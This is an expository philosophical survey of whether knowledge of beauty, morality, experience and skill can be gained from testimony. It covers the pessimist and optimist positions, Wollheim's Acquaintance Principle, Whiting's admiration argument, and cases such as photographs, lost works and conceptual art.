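# What can be learned from another's word about beauty, morality, experience and skill

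## Testimony and the claim that some knowledge must be first-hand

Testimony, as philosophers use the word, is telling someone that something is so, in speech or in writing. A friend's remark that the bakery has closed is testimony, and so is a sentence in a history book. A large share of what people know comes from testimony. Hopkins (2006), in *How to Form Aesthetic Belief*, gives the examples of geography, history and the details of one's friends' lives. Gelfert (2018) writes in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree it is an important source of knowledge and mainly argue about how and when it works.

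Some philosophers have long suspected that certain things cannot be learned from another's word. In 1790 Immanuel Kant wrote that if a man does not find a poem beautiful, a hundred voices praising it will not win his inner agreement. *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats that passage as the apparent start of the debate over whether one can judge something beautiful on another's word. Some philosophers have similar doubts about morality. It is also commonly said that a person must experience a taste or a pain, or perform a physical skill, to know it. It is far from obvious that these exceptions all have the same cause.

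### Why a person's word is normally enough

A traveller asks a railway clerk when the next train to Porto leaves. The clerk checks the timetable in front of him and says 14:10, and she believes him. If he is right, she now knows when the train leaves, even though she has not seen the timetable. Nobody would think her careless for relying on him. She can plan her lunch around the time and tell it to the next person in the queue as a plain fact. Similarly, hardly anyone who knows that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal has checked it against anything except more testimony.

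Philosophers disagree about what justifies believing another person's word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main answers. Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs her own reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The traveller has such reasons, since clerks read from timetables and gain nothing by lying about them. A three-year-old listening to a parent seems to have none, yet most people would say that the child learns something. Non-reductionists, whose view goes back to Thomas Reid, hold that every hearer has a right to believe what people tell her unless she has grounds for doubt. This also lets the traveller believe the clerk, but it seems to let a reader believe an anonymous blogger whom he has no particular reason to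 doubt or to trust, which looks gullible.

A speaker may not even need to believe what she says for her hearers to learn it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a creationist schoolteacher who tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The teacher does not believe this, but she faithfully reports what she has read in textbooks. Lackey argues that the pupils can still come to know it. Philosophers who hold that testimony only passes on knowledge the speaker already has must dispute the example or refine their view. If Lackey is right, a hearer can sometimes gain knowledge from reliable words whatever the speaker believes, which matters for anyone who hears about beauty or pain from a person repeating what others have said.

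### Bare verdicts, and taking them on trust

A friend who calls a film superb and then describes its photography in detail gives her hearer a basis for his own judgment. If he ends up agreeing, it is hard to tell whether he does so because of her word or because of her description. To separate the two, philosophers mostly discuss pure testimony, in which the speaker offers a verdict on her own word, without reasons or description, such as "That painting is beautiful".

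Deference is believing something because another person says so, without checking the claim oneself. Someone who is told that a painting is good may look into the speaker's record or consider whether he has a motive to flatter the painter, but she is still deferring if she then believes him without looking at the painting. She can also refuse to defer without dismissing the speaker, by suspending judgement and treating his remark as a good reason to go and look.

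### Three cases where it seems odd

Someone who hears from a friend that a film is a masterpiece might naturally want to see it. It would be less natural for her to form the settled opinion that it is a masterpiece without having seen any of it.

The second case concerns right and wrong. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* describes Melanie, who regards Maggie as an expert on the ethics of eating meat. Melanie asks for Maggie's position, hears that eating meat is wrong, and adopts that belief without asking for the arguments. The example must also assume that Maggie knows no relevant non-moral fact that Melanie lacks. Otherwise Melanie might be learning how farms treat pigs, which nobody objects to. Hills (2013) notes in *Moral Testimony* that it is fine to trust a friend on whether animals can suffer. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, draws the same contrast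 between non-moral and moral testimony, comparing being told that it is raining with being told that some war is unjust.

In the third case, a woman who has given birth describes it honestly and at length to someone who never has, and he says, "Now I know what childbirth is like." He has learned how long it took, where it hurt and what frightened her, and he is right to believe all of it. The problem here is different from the one in the film and meat cases. There the hearer can adopt the speaker's claim and the worry is whether she should, whereas this listener can accept everything he is told and still not know what childbirth is like.

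Hills's puzzle about morality is how it can be unacceptable, or even peculiar, to trust someone on a moral matter if one could come to know something by doing so. The puzzle depends on the assumptions that moral knowledge exists, that testimony can supply it, and that gaining knowledge is always acceptable. Giving up any of these would remove the puzzle, but none is easy to give up. If there were no moral knowledge, for example, Melanie would have no reason to ask Maggie, but she would also have no reason to think the question through for herself, which is what the people who find her deference odd want her to do.

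### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimists about testimony in a given domain hold that deference there is illegitimate in a way that it is not for ordinary facts. Optimists deny this. *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (Hopkins 2011) treats the disagreement as being about a difference in kind, so an optimist can admit that good informants about films are scarcer than good informants about trains. Aaron Meskin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the optimists, thinks that verdicts on art are on the whole unreliable, because snobbery makes people insincere and poor education makes them incompetent. He remains an optimist because, on his account, these are ordinary failings of informants that happen to be common in this field.

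Hopkins then distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. Unavailability pessimism is the view that testimony in the domain cannot give knowledge. Unusability pessimism is the view that testimony can give knowledge, but that a further norm about what one may properly believe forbids relying on it. One candidate for such a norm in aesthetics is the Acquaintance Principle, Richard Wollheim's claim that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects.

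Unavailability and unusability pessimists disagree about informants with perfect records. Suppose that Ana's friend always sees films before she does. The friend has judged two hundred films, and each time Ana has seen the film and found the friend right. Now the friend says that a new film is excellent, and it is. If the friend had the same record in forecasting the weather and correctly said that it would rain, Ana would know that it would. The unavailability pessimist has to say that she nevertheless does not know that the film is excellent. The unusability pessimist can say that this knowledge is available to her but that she should not believe the film is excellent until she has seen it. An optimist sees nothing wrong with her believing it now.

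Hopkins thinks the case counts against unavailability, since inferring from a long record is a legitimate way to learn anything. A defender of unavailability could reply that perhaps people do not normally learn from testimony by calculating track records. Perhaps knowledge passes directly from a speaker who has it to a hearer with no reason for doubt, and this normal route is closed in aesthetics. But then Ana did nothing wrong by inferring from a track record, and the pessimist no longer has the fault he set out to explain.

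A better objection is that two hundred agreements show that the friend's taste matches Ana's, but not that either of them is a good judge of films. Rebecca Wallbank has pressed a point of this kind. It weakens the comparison with the weather, where rain settles the matter independently of anyone's taste. But it weakens Ana's own first-hand verdicts just as much, so it is a poor way to show that her verdicts are knowledge and her friend's word is not.

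Unusability faces its own difficulty, because it is strange to say that someone could gain knowledge by accepting another's word and yet ought not to believe it. Hopkins responds with an example from expert practice. A chemist may think a colleague's judgement is at least as good as hers, and accept that his word offers her knowledge. She may still decline to adopt his answer to a central question in her field until she has worked through it, because settling such questions for herself is part of her job. Hopkins grants that this habit helps a scientific community catch its errors, and that the chemist's rule therefore bears indirectly on the standing of any belief her colleagues offer her. But he argues that the rule does not determine whether such a belief would count as knowledge, and that she may feel bound by it even when she has no real doubt that it would. It is less clear whether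 she really withholds belief. An opponent could say that she believes her colleague and merely refuses to stop working on the problem. If so, the example supports a duty to inquire but not a norm against believing.

Few pessimists forbid deference in every case. Wollheim held that aesthetic judgements do not pass from person to person "except within very narrow limits". Hills reports wide agreement that children may take moral matters on trust, and perhaps adults too if they have good reason to think their own judgement biased. Hopkins allows a filmgoer to choose a film on a friend's recommendation, since she cannot see everything that is showing to find out what is worth seeing. A pessimist who makes many exceptions and an optimist who thinks little of most critics could therefore agree about nearly every actual case, but they would still disagree about why deference goes wrong when it does.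 The pessimist thinks aesthetics or morality has a norm that does not apply to train times, while the optimist thinks the norms are the same everywhere but informants about beauty or morality are worse than informants about train times.

One way to test this is to see whether the oddity goes away when the informant is more reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of the aesthetic debate reports that people's sense that something is amiss tends to stay fairly stable even when a story guarantees that the speaker is competent and sincere. That favours the pessimists, but it is only evidence about intuitions. The same survey cites work by James Andow suggesting that ordinary people are more wary of testimony in general than philosophers are. If so, the contrast with train times may be less sharp than the philosophical examples make it look.

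### What might not get across

When people say that someone cannot really learn a thing from another's word, they may have any of four failures in mind.

Of the things testimony might fail to pass on, the first is true belief, which is also what it passes on best. Someone told that eating meat is wrong can obviously come to believe it. Unavailability pessimists deny that this belief can count as knowledge, and everyone else holds that it can.

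A hearer may also fail to understand why the judgement is true. Pure testimony by definition gives no reasons, and adding them may not be enough. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain why in her own words and reach the right verdict on a similar act that nobody has discussed with her. A person can memorise an explanation without being able to do either.

Testimony does not give the listener the experience it describes. Someone who hears that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing has not been harrowed by it, and the listener in the childbirth case has not been in labour. Optimists readily concede this. Meskin, for example, grants that testimony may never provide aesthetic experience or artistic appreciation.

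The last is an ability. Hills says that swimming and riding a bicycle, for example, are hard to learn from an explanation of what to do, but she doesn't say it is impossible. How much instruction can help surely varies from skill to skill.

These four can overlap. Hills thinks that moral understanding is itself largely a set of abilities, which people acquire through practice, as they do other abilities. But treating the four as one makes pessimism look easier to establish than it is. No optimist claims that testimony delivers everything of value, so a pessimist who shows that the filmgoer has not experienced the film, or that Melanie does not understand why meat-eating is wrong, still has to explain why someone without that experience or understanding should not hold the belief.

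The gap between a belief and everything else that might come with it matters most to learners who have little except reports to go on. People blind from birth are in that position about colour, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, are in it about a much wider range of things. Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of each passage. They usually then train it on examples and ratings of good answers. A model trained on text alone therefore learns about sunsets, soups and broken promises only from written reports, whether or not anything in it should be called a belief.

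## A critic's word on a film one has not seen

Evelyn has never seen *Citizen Kane*. The editor of the film magazine *Sight and Sound* tells her, without giving reasons, that it is one of the greatest films ever made, and she believes him. Alison Hills, whose example is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks it would be odd for Evelyn "simply to take his word". The editor is a better informant than the friends in most examples of this kind. He has seen the film, presumably knows many others to compare it with, and has no obvious reason to lie. If he is also right, Evelyn has a true belief from a well-placed speaker, which would normally be enough for knowledge if the belief were about a train time. An unavailability pessimist has to explain why Evelyn still does not know that the film is great.

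### The Acquaintance Principle

In his remark about the hundred voices, Kant writes that a man who does not find a poem beautiful sees that "the agreement of others gives no valid proof" that it is. Kant says hardly anything more about testimony and moves on to what he considers an even greater obstacle, which is that nobody can prove by rules that a thing is beautiful. Such a rule, which he calls a principle of taste, would state that anything with certain features is beautiful, so a person could deduce from it that a building is beautiful without ever looking at it.

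Lopes (2009), in *Aesthetic Acquaintance*, finds three claims in Kant. First, people do not adopt verdicts on beauty just because others voice them. Second, hearing such a verdict gives a person little or no right to adopt it, which would explain why people don't. Third, people have a full right to some verdicts on beauty because they have looked or listened for themselves. A pessimist who follows Kant must therefore avoid any explanation that implies everyone's verdicts are worthless.

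Wollheim stated the Acquaintance Principle in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). He wrote that aesthetic judgements "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and that one person can pass them to another only within "very narrow limits". He did not argue for the principle, because he thought people in aesthetics already accepted it. He did not think it applied to moral judgements.

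Hopkins finds two faults in this wording. Wollheim makes an exception for passing judgements on, but none for first-hand experience. But if Evelyn could properly adopt the editor's judgement within the narrow limits, her judgement would not rest on her own experience, so the exception should apply to the first-hand requirement too. The contrast with morality is also awkward. Many philosophers think that people should not take moral beliefs on trust either, yet hardly anyone thinks you have to witness a theft to judge it wrong. If testimony fails in morality for some reason unconnected with first-hand experience, perhaps it fails in aesthetics for the same reason, in which case the Acquaintance Principle would be the wrong explanation.

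Hopkins restates the principle to say that a person's belief on an aesthetic matter is legitimate only if she has experienced the object for herself. He then strengthens it, because someone could stand in front of a painting and still reach her verdict by applying a rule. The stronger version also requires her to grasp, from her experience, that the belief is true. Under this version, Evelyn could watch all of *Citizen Kane* and still have no right to call it great, if she saw nothing great in it and was only repeating the editor.

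Even this version needs some limits. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, points out that she can reasonably believe there are great poems in Chinese although she has read none. A defender can reply that the principle concerns only particular works, but Fileva thinks the defender must then explain why particular works are different. Photographs and lost works are further problems for the principle.

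### What "judgement" and "must" could mean

"Evelyn judges *Citizen Kane* to be great" could mean that she believes it is great, or that she appreciates the film, which involves experiencing its qualities and finding them valuable. If Wollheim's principle is about appreciation, it is true and nobody disputes it, since no optimist thinks Evelyn has appreciated a film she has not watched.

Lopes develops a version of this second reading with the example of the Nakasen-do, an old highway in Japan. A photograph can show that the road is beautiful only by showing some of the features that seem to make it so, such as its twists and turns, whereas a speaker can call it beautiful without mentioning any feature. Lopes calls a state an "aesthetic judgement" only if it resembles the photograph in this respect, and an "aesthetic belief" if it resembles the speaker's statement. One person can pass an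 aesthetic judgement to another with a picture but not with words. In these terms, Evelyn has acquired an aesthetic belief but no aesthetic judgement, which does not imply that anything is wrong with her belief.

Lopes uses the distinction to explain a story that the philosopher Alan Tormey told in 1973 in support of the pessimists. A man tells an acquaintance that a fresco in Mantua is subtler and better composed than those of Perugino and Pinturicchio. The acquaintance says he had not known that the man had been to Italy lately. The man admits that he has not, and that he heard this from someone else. Tormey thinks the man has been caught out. Lopes agrees that the surprise is natural if the acquaintance thought he was hearing criticism, whose purpose is to guide people's experience of a work. But people also pass on verdicts to help one another decide where to go and what to see, and Lopes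 thinks second-hand verdicts are perfectly acceptable for that.

This reading, on which optimists are talking about belief and pessimists about appreciation, doesn't end the dispute, because some pessimists, including Hopkins, explicitly mean belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Wollheim's own remarks show that he was open to several readings, at least one of them about knowledge. Fileva compares the narrow sense of "judgement" to perceptual judgement, which makes it look harmless. In one sense, nobody makes a perceptual judgement that it is raining unless she has seen or felt the rain, but it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with being told that it is raining.

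There is a similar choice about how to read "must". Unavailability pessimists take it as a condition on knowledge, and unusability pessimists take it as some other norm. Thi Nguyen, who takes the second view, thinks that in aesthetic life people mainly value the activity of forming judgements. He compares deferring to another's judgement to taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. Fileva doubts that this covers all the cases. Someone who copies the answers to a crossword spoils it for herself, but she accepts that the printed answers are right. Filmgoers often keep their own verdicts after hearing that better judges disagree, and Nguyen's account does not explain why they are still so stubborn once they have had their turn at judging.

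Unavailability pessimists have offered several arguments for their reading.

### Each beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way

One argument starts from Frank Sibley's claim that no description of a thing's plain features, such as its shape or colour, can imply that it has an aesthetic quality such as grace. Lopes illustrates this with the curve *y*(*x*² + *a*²) = *a*³. The equation fixes the curve's shape exactly but does not imply that the curve is graceful.

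Michael Tanner and Cain Todd have taken pessimism further in this direction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reconstructs the argument, aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic ones, but no law connects the two, so each beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way. To understand the claim that *Citizen Kane* is great, Evelyn would therefore have to grasp the particular way in which it is great, and she can only do that by watching it. Until then she does not properly understand what the editor has told her, so she cannot know it.

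Malcolm Budd replies that understanding a claim takes less than this. Someone may need to have seen green things to understand "the door is green", but she does not need to have seen that door's exact shade. Likewise, Evelyn needs a reasonable general grasp of what it is for a film to be great, which she can get from other films. Shades of green do resemble one another far more than great films do, as a pessimist could point out, but Evelyn surely understands the editor well enough to wonder whether he is right, buy a ticket to find out, and say afterwards that he was. She could do none of this if his sentence had meant little to her before she saw the film.

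Sibley's point also falls short of the pessimist's conclusion. If no rule leads from plain features to beauty, then Evelyn could not work out that the film is great from a summary of its plot and camerawork. But she is relying on the editor's word, and Hopkins himself notes that a person who relies on testimony does not infer anything from the object's other properties. If she infers at all, she does so from the speaker's reliability and motives. The editor has watched the film and used whatever taste such judgements require, and the absence of rules does not explain why he cannot then tell her what he found.

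### Whiting's argument from admiration

Whiting (2015), in *The Glass is Half Empty*, argues for unavailability by asking what a second-hand belief about art can support. In his main example, a friend tells Harry that Rembrandt's *Abraham's Sacrifice* is good, and says nothing else about it. Harry believes him and comes to admire the painting because it is good, but he has no idea what is good about it. Whiting expects most people to find this admiration unreasonable. In another example, Hayley hears over the phone that Kelly has run a marathon in under three hours, and admires her for it. Hayley's admiration seems sensible, though she did not see the race either.

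The argument then runs as follows:

1. If it is rational to believe that a thing is good, and no other belief gets in the way, one would expect it to be rational to admire the thing.
2. Harry believes that the painting is good, and no other belief gets in the way.
3. It is not rational for Harry to admire the painting.
4. The best explanation of this is that his belief is not rational.
5. Nobody knows something that it is irrational for them to believe, so Harry does not know that the painting is good.

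Because step 4 is an inference to the best explanation, Whiting has to deal with rival explanations. One is that admiration requires first-hand experience, while belief does not. Whiting replies that Hayley's admiration does not require it. He thinks a rule for paintings only would be strange if it covered admiring a painting but not thinking well of it. Another is that a person can only admire the particular way in which a painting is good, and Harry knows nothing about that. Whiting answers that the friend could tell Harry that there is a particular way in which the painting is good, and Harry could admire it for being good in that way, whatever it is, but he would still be unreasonable.

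A more troublesome objection is that Harry might want to see the painting after hearing his friend praise it, and this desire seems entirely rational. If his belief that the painting is good can support that desire, the objection goes, the belief must be rational too. Whiting responds that the desire rests on a different belief, either that his friend thinks the painting good or that it is probably good. He has no objection to Harry's forming either belief from testimony. He notes that people often explain why they want to see a film by saying "because it's supposed to be good".

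On this reply, Evelyn can learn from the editor that *Citizen Kane* is very probably great. The only remaining dispute is whether she may drop the "very probably", as people routinely do when they are told about trains. Fileva remarks that a view hardly counts as pessimism if testimony can support beliefs about what is probably good.

Fileva also thinks the argument proves too much. By the same reasoning, nobody could rationally believe on another's word that a person is admirable unless they could also rationally admire that person on another's word. Suppose a truthful aunt tells a boy that his grandfather did something admirable in the war, but will not say what. Surely the boy may believe her. If it is also reasonable for him to admire his grandfather a little, then a bare verdict can support admiration, and Harry's admiration is no longer obviously foolish. If it is not reasonable, then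 a rational belief can fail to support admiration, and Harry's belief may be rational too. Whiting leaves open whether his argument extends to moral value, so he could say that the boy should not believe his aunt either, but few people would find that easier to accept than the optimism he is attacking.

Whiting ends by suggesting why bare verdicts might fail. Following T. M. Scanlon, he proposes that calling a painting good means saying it has other features that give people reason to admire it. Its goodness is not a further reason. Harry doesn't know of any of those features, so nothing he believes makes it rational for him to admire the painting. Whiting adds that if it is in no way reasonable to admire a thing, it cannot be reasonable to think there is a reason to admire it.

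Whiting accepts that, if this explanation is right, nobody can have a bare piece of aesthetic knowledge from any source. This creates a problem about memory. Fileva read Stendhal's *The Red and the Black* thirty years ago and remembers almost nothing except that she concluded it was good. She discusses the case in connection with a different principle and does not rely on it, because a pessimist can say that memory merely preserves a right she earned by reading the book. But on Whiting's explanation, the problem with Harry's belief is that it is bare, and Fileva's is now almost as bare. Whiting would have to say that she once knew the novel was good and stopped knowing it as she forgot the story. He does say that the main argument can stand without this explanation, so a pessimist who dislikes the result could keep the argument and look for another account of why it works.

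### If there is no common fact to pass on

Other arguments for unavailability depend on what kind of claim "*Citizen Kane* is great" is. According to a simple form of expressivism, it only expresses a feeling and cannot be true. Evelyn then cannot learn from the editor that the film is great. But the editor cannot know it either, and Evelyn still cannot know it after seeing the film. Meskin and Lopes both object that this removes the difference between first-hand and second-hand verdicts that the pessimist set out to explain. The same objection applies to the error theory, on which all aesthetic claims are false.

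More sophisticated expressivists, using methods that Simon Blackburn developed, explain how people can properly speak of truth and knowledge even though aesthetic claims express attitudes. On this view the editor can know that the film is great, and it is then hard to see why he could not pass that knowledge on to Evelyn by telling her. In ethics, the expressivist Allan Gibbard holds that, under the right conditions, if another person finds a norm credible, we must count that in favour of accepting it ourselves. Jon Robson and Rebecca Wallbank write in their Stanford Encyclopedia entry that they know of no expressivist who defends optimism in aesthetics. But Gibbard's position shows that expressivists need a separate argument to reach pessimism.

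Relativists hold that aesthetic truth varies with the standards of a person or group. This gives first-hand verdicts an advantage, because Evelyn can be sure that she shares her own standards but not that she shares the editor's. Meskin replies by considering people who are known to have similar tastes. If Evelyn and the editor have the same standards, the relativist has no remaining reason to reject his word, but believing him without seeing the film seems about as odd as before. A plausible relativist must also explain why people often agree about art, argue about it with reasons and treat some judges as better than others. The more of this the relativist explains, the more room there is for learning from the better judges. James Andow, who has explored relativist accounts of aesthetic testimony, seems willing to allow that such testimony sometimes gives knowledge.

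### Bad informants and informants nobody can check

Meskin explains the oddity by arguing that snobbery and poor education make most verdicts on art unreliable, which requires no special rule for aesthetics. If he is right, a listener at a party would be sensible to distrust a stranger's verdict on an opera. The account works less well for Evelyn, since the editor has the relevant education and the sense of oddity tends to remain after assurances about the speaker. Meskin could say that bad informants have taught hearers to be wary even of good ones. It is also hard to test whether most verdicts on art are unreliable, since one would need to know which were right.

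Wallbank builds on that difficulty. She thinks the problem is more that hearers have no adequate way to check whether aesthetic informants are reliable than that the informants are unreliable. As in the case of Ana and her friend, a record of agreement would mainly show a shared taste. The doubt also covers Evelyn's own verdicts. A hearer who fully accepted it would suspend judgement about the greatness of *Citizen Kane* even after seeing it, an objection Hopkins has raised to accounts of this kind. Fileva cites Nguyen's argument that people can still gain something from the competence of others in areas where no independent test exists.

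Robson thinks the burden of proof lies with the pessimists. People may form nearly every kind of belief on another's word, so if aesthetic judgements are beliefs in the usual sense, he argues, optimism more or less follows. Todd appears to accept this conditional but concludes that aesthetic judgements cannot be ordinary beliefs, because deference in aesthetics is illegitimate. The dispute therefore depends on whether Evelyn has a belief at all, and it is hard to deny that she has. Lopes observes that a person who hears that the Nakasen-do is beautiful may add it to his itinerary and advise other travellers to go there, and asks what more it could take for him to believe it. Evelyn might similarly recommend *Citizen Kane* to a friend or set an evening aside for it. She would then have an ordinary belief, which by Robson's reasoning she may form on another's word unless someone can identify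 a rule against it. There may still be such a rule, but the candidates so far have not been convincing.

### Why Evelyn still seems odd

Even if the optimists are right, they have to explain why so many philosophers share Hills's reaction. Fileva approaches this through Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*, in which a teacher called Miss Beevor is convinced that her unmusical pupil Cordelia is a gifted violinist. She takes Cordelia to play for a famous teacher, Hans Fechter, who is appalled. Fileva thinks Miss Beevor could reasonably conclude from Fechter's verdict alone that Cordelia is not a genius, even though she has heard Cordelia play many times herself.

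From this Fileva develops an optimism that treats verdicts on art like expert opinions. Almost anyone can tell you that it is raining, but if you look out of the window you will trust your own eyes over their word. In art, you have no good reason to believe a randomly chosen person, but you may believe someone better qualified than you are, even against your own impression. On this view Evelyn may believe the editor now, and may go on believing him if the film bores her. Hopkins once argued that a friend's recommendation should count for nothing after one has seen the film. Fileva replies that this is because friends are usually no better at judging films than we are, and that a good critic's opinion can still count after we have seen the film.

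She then argues that deferring seems wrong because it is often against our interests. Most people who go to films want to find things they enjoy and to think well of their own taste. Someone who has accepted that *Citizen Kane* is great and then finds it dull has to admit that her taste is lacking, try to make herself like it, or tell herself she would enjoy it on a better day. Fileva describes people who think of themselves as lovers of Bergman and Tarkovsky but spend their evenings watching popular television. It is more comfortable not to defer. Few of us mind deferring about cosmology, because few of us hope to be good judges of it. Where a verdict has consequences for other people, as when Miss Beevor has to decide whether to encourage a pupil to pursue a career, Fileva thinks deferring becomes quite appropriate. Robson offers a less forgiving explanation, that people refuse to defer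 because they overrate their abilities.

This explains well why people cling to their own opinions after hearing that critics disagree. It is less persuasive about Evelyn, who has not seen the film and has no opinion to protect. An onlooker who finds her belief odd seems to think that she is not entitled to it, rather than that she has harmed her own chances of enjoying herself. Fileva has to say that he senses a real drawback of deferring and mistakes it for a fault in the belief. That is possible, but the explanation would be stronger if people's reactions to Evelyn changed with how much she stood to lose.

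It also matters how common the reaction is, and philosophers' own reports conflict. Lopes says his intuitions contradict Kant's, since he regularly picks films and exhibitions based on what others tell him. Robson doubts that people know where their opinions come from, and cites evidence that they take more of their aesthetic beliefs from others than they think. Meskin suspects that any real reluctance could come from a popular belief that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, which most philosophers of art think is false.

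According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Andow's 2019 study suggests that people without philosophical training are wary of aesthetic testimony and also more wary than most philosophers of aesthetic judgement in general. Someone with both doubts would naturally think poorly of Evelyn's belief, which is an aesthetic judgement based on testimony, without accepting any special rule against forming aesthetic judgements that way. The reaction would support pessimism only if people thought worse of her belief than these two general doubts would lead one to expect.

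Andow's findings do not help the optimist much either, since people who distrust testimony in general are unlikely to say that Evelyn knows the film is great. But the findings make it risky for either side to rely on what seems obvious about her. Whiting's argument is less exposed to this problem because it relies on a reaction to Harry's admiration, and he believes this reaction is more widespread than the reaction to second-hand belief. His only evidence for this is his own experience of how people respond.

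## Photographs, lost works and conceptual art

People often hold opinions about the beauty of things they have never seen. Most people who think the Taj Mahal is beautiful have not been to Agra, and nobody alive has seen a painting by Apelles, whom Pliny the Elder ranked above every other painter. If these opinions are legitimate, the Acquaintance Principle is false as Wollheim stated it. Its defenders have mostly responded by revising it to allow for the exceptions, and each revision concedes part of the original claim.

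### Photographs and reproductions

Hopkins accepts that people can know from pictures alone that a building is beautiful or a car clumsy. If he had to choose between this claim and the principle, he would change the principle. He rejects the easier reply that seeing a picture of the Taj Mahal is a way of seeing the Taj Mahal, because the two experiences are very different.

Accepting judgements of beauty based on pictures does not require accepting those based on testimony, because a photograph only shows a thing's features, as Lopes noted of the Nakasen-do. Two people can agree about everything a photograph of the Taj Mahal shows and still disagree about whether the building is beautiful. Hopkins adds that a viewer can enjoy the building's beauty in the picture, as well as learn about it. His modified principle therefore allows a person to judge a thing she has experienced, seen in a picture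 or imagined in sensory detail, provided she grasps in that experience that her judgement is true. He includes imagination because people often decide which clothes go together before trying them on.

Philosophers call a stand-in of this kind an aesthetic surrogate. Sauchelli (2023), in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, adopts Paisley Livingston's definition. A surrogate must directly present enough of the original's relevant aesthetic features or, if it is a depiction, let the viewer observe enough of the original's relevant features. Resemblance alone is not enough. Two pebbles on different beaches may look exactly alike, but someone who has seen only one, and knows of no connection between them, is not entitled to judge the other. If she has held both and noticed that they match, Sauchelli thinks she can lose one and still judge it by looking at the other.

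How much of a work a reproduction must preserve depends on the judgement being made. Hopkins thinks that reproductions preserve the blandness of Edward Hopper's paintings but lose much of Cézanne's intensity. *Layered Imaginative Acquaintance* (Tooming 2026) discusses Barbara Savedoff's argument that even the best photographs fail to capture a painting's scale and the thickness of its paint. A postcard might therefore entitle someone to call a painting's composition balanced but not to praise its surface. Louise Hanson concludes that one object is a surrogate for another only with respect to some kind of judgement.

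### Lost paintings and performances

Photographs cannot show us Apelles's paintings, since none survives. Performances often leave little behind too. Jollimore, in *Beauty Always Dies*, observes that a dance disappears once the dancers have performed it, leaving recordings, reviews, memories and sometimes a notated score. To learn about a dancer who died before film, people mostly have to rely on what others wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Laetz has used lost works and performances as evidence for optimism, because a second-hand verdict on them seems much less odd than one on a film that is still showing.

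The best defence comes from Hopkins's later work on pessimism, where he says that the norms he proposes lapse in some circumstances. An obvious example is when nobody can see the work any more, since a rule that people should see for themselves then has little point.

Only unusability pessimists can use this defence. If the principle states what knowledge requires, losing the paintings cannot relax it, because evidence does not improve when better evidence is impossible to get. An unavailability pessimist therefore has to say that nobody now knows that Apelles painted well, however many competent witnesses agreed. A pessimist could accept this, but would then be treating past art quite differently from past battles, which historians also know only from reports and remains.

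### Natural beauty and mathematical proofs

Aaron Meskin points to two further kinds of verdict that people seem readier to take on trust. The first is about nature. If a traveller returns from Norway and says a fjord is beautiful, believing her hardly seems strange. The principle cannot lapse on the ground that the fjord is gone, since her hearer could go and see it. Nor can it lapse because the journey is expensive, or it would lapse for most of the world's museums too. Meskin's own explanation is better, since snobbery probably distorts opinions about fjords less than opinions about opera, but it is one that an optimist about aesthetic testimony would give.

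*Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* offers a more extreme case. A machine copies a man called Quaid, leaving one Quaid on Earth and another, at first indistinguishable, on Mars. The Quaid on Mars sees the volcano Olympus Mons and reports that it is beautiful. The paper argues that the Quaid on Earth can now properly believe this, say it and act on it, because his informant has exactly the same taste. The Quaid on Mars still understands the mountain's beauty better. Since the speaker and hearer share the same standards, the belief does seem acceptable. The example shows less about ordinary travellers, whose tastes are not exact copies of their hearers' tastes.

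Meskin's other kind of verdict concerns mathematical proofs. A student who follows a proof has experienced it first-hand, in the only way anyone can. Sauchelli notes that most aestheticians do not equate acquaintance with sensory perception, so this student's case creates no difficulty for the principle. The difficult case is a student who has not yet followed a proof but believes her professor's remark that it is beautiful.

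A defender can say that "beautiful" in mathematics is a metaphor for something like simplicity, so the student has not formed an aesthetic judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to a sceptical discussion of this proposal by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein. The proposal looks doubtful, because a mathematician can call a proof simple but dull, or admire a long and complicated one. If beauty in proofs is real beauty, the defender has to either explain why the student may take her professor's word for it or deny that she may.

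### Reputations everyone accepts

Someone who has never listened to Mozart can say that he was a great composer without surprising anybody. Jerrold Levinson has drawn attention to aesthetic matters of this sort, which seem to be common knowledge. Simon Blackburn's remarks suggest a defence of pessimism, that a sentence that sounds like a verdict is sometimes a report of what people generally think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the claim that Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world. The speaker cannot seriously mean to compare her with millions of unknown women, so it is more charitable to take him as reporting her reputation. Pessimists don't object to learning about reputations from others.

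Blackburn's reading fits Cleopatra better than Mozart. Suppose a contrarian replies that Mozart was overrated. He agrees that Mozart has a great reputation, so he would not be contradicting the speaker if she had only reported that reputation, yet he plainly is. If she retreated under pressure and said, "Well, that's what everyone says," Blackburn's reading would suit her. But she might also insist that Mozart really was great and point out that generations of musicians have thought so. It is hard to see what she has done wrong. Her evidence is much better than a single editor's word, and if that is what makes her belief acceptable, the difference is only one of degree, whereas the pessimist needs a difference in kind.

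### Conceptual art

In conceptual art, the thought behind a work often matters more than its appearance. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a urinal that he signed and offered to an exhibition as a sculpture. Many people judge it witty or fraudulent while knowing little more about it than this description. Hanson argues that a description can put someone in a position to judge the artistic value of such works. Surrogates do not obviously help the principle here, because a photograph can stand in for a painting by looking like it, while a description does not look like the work it describes.

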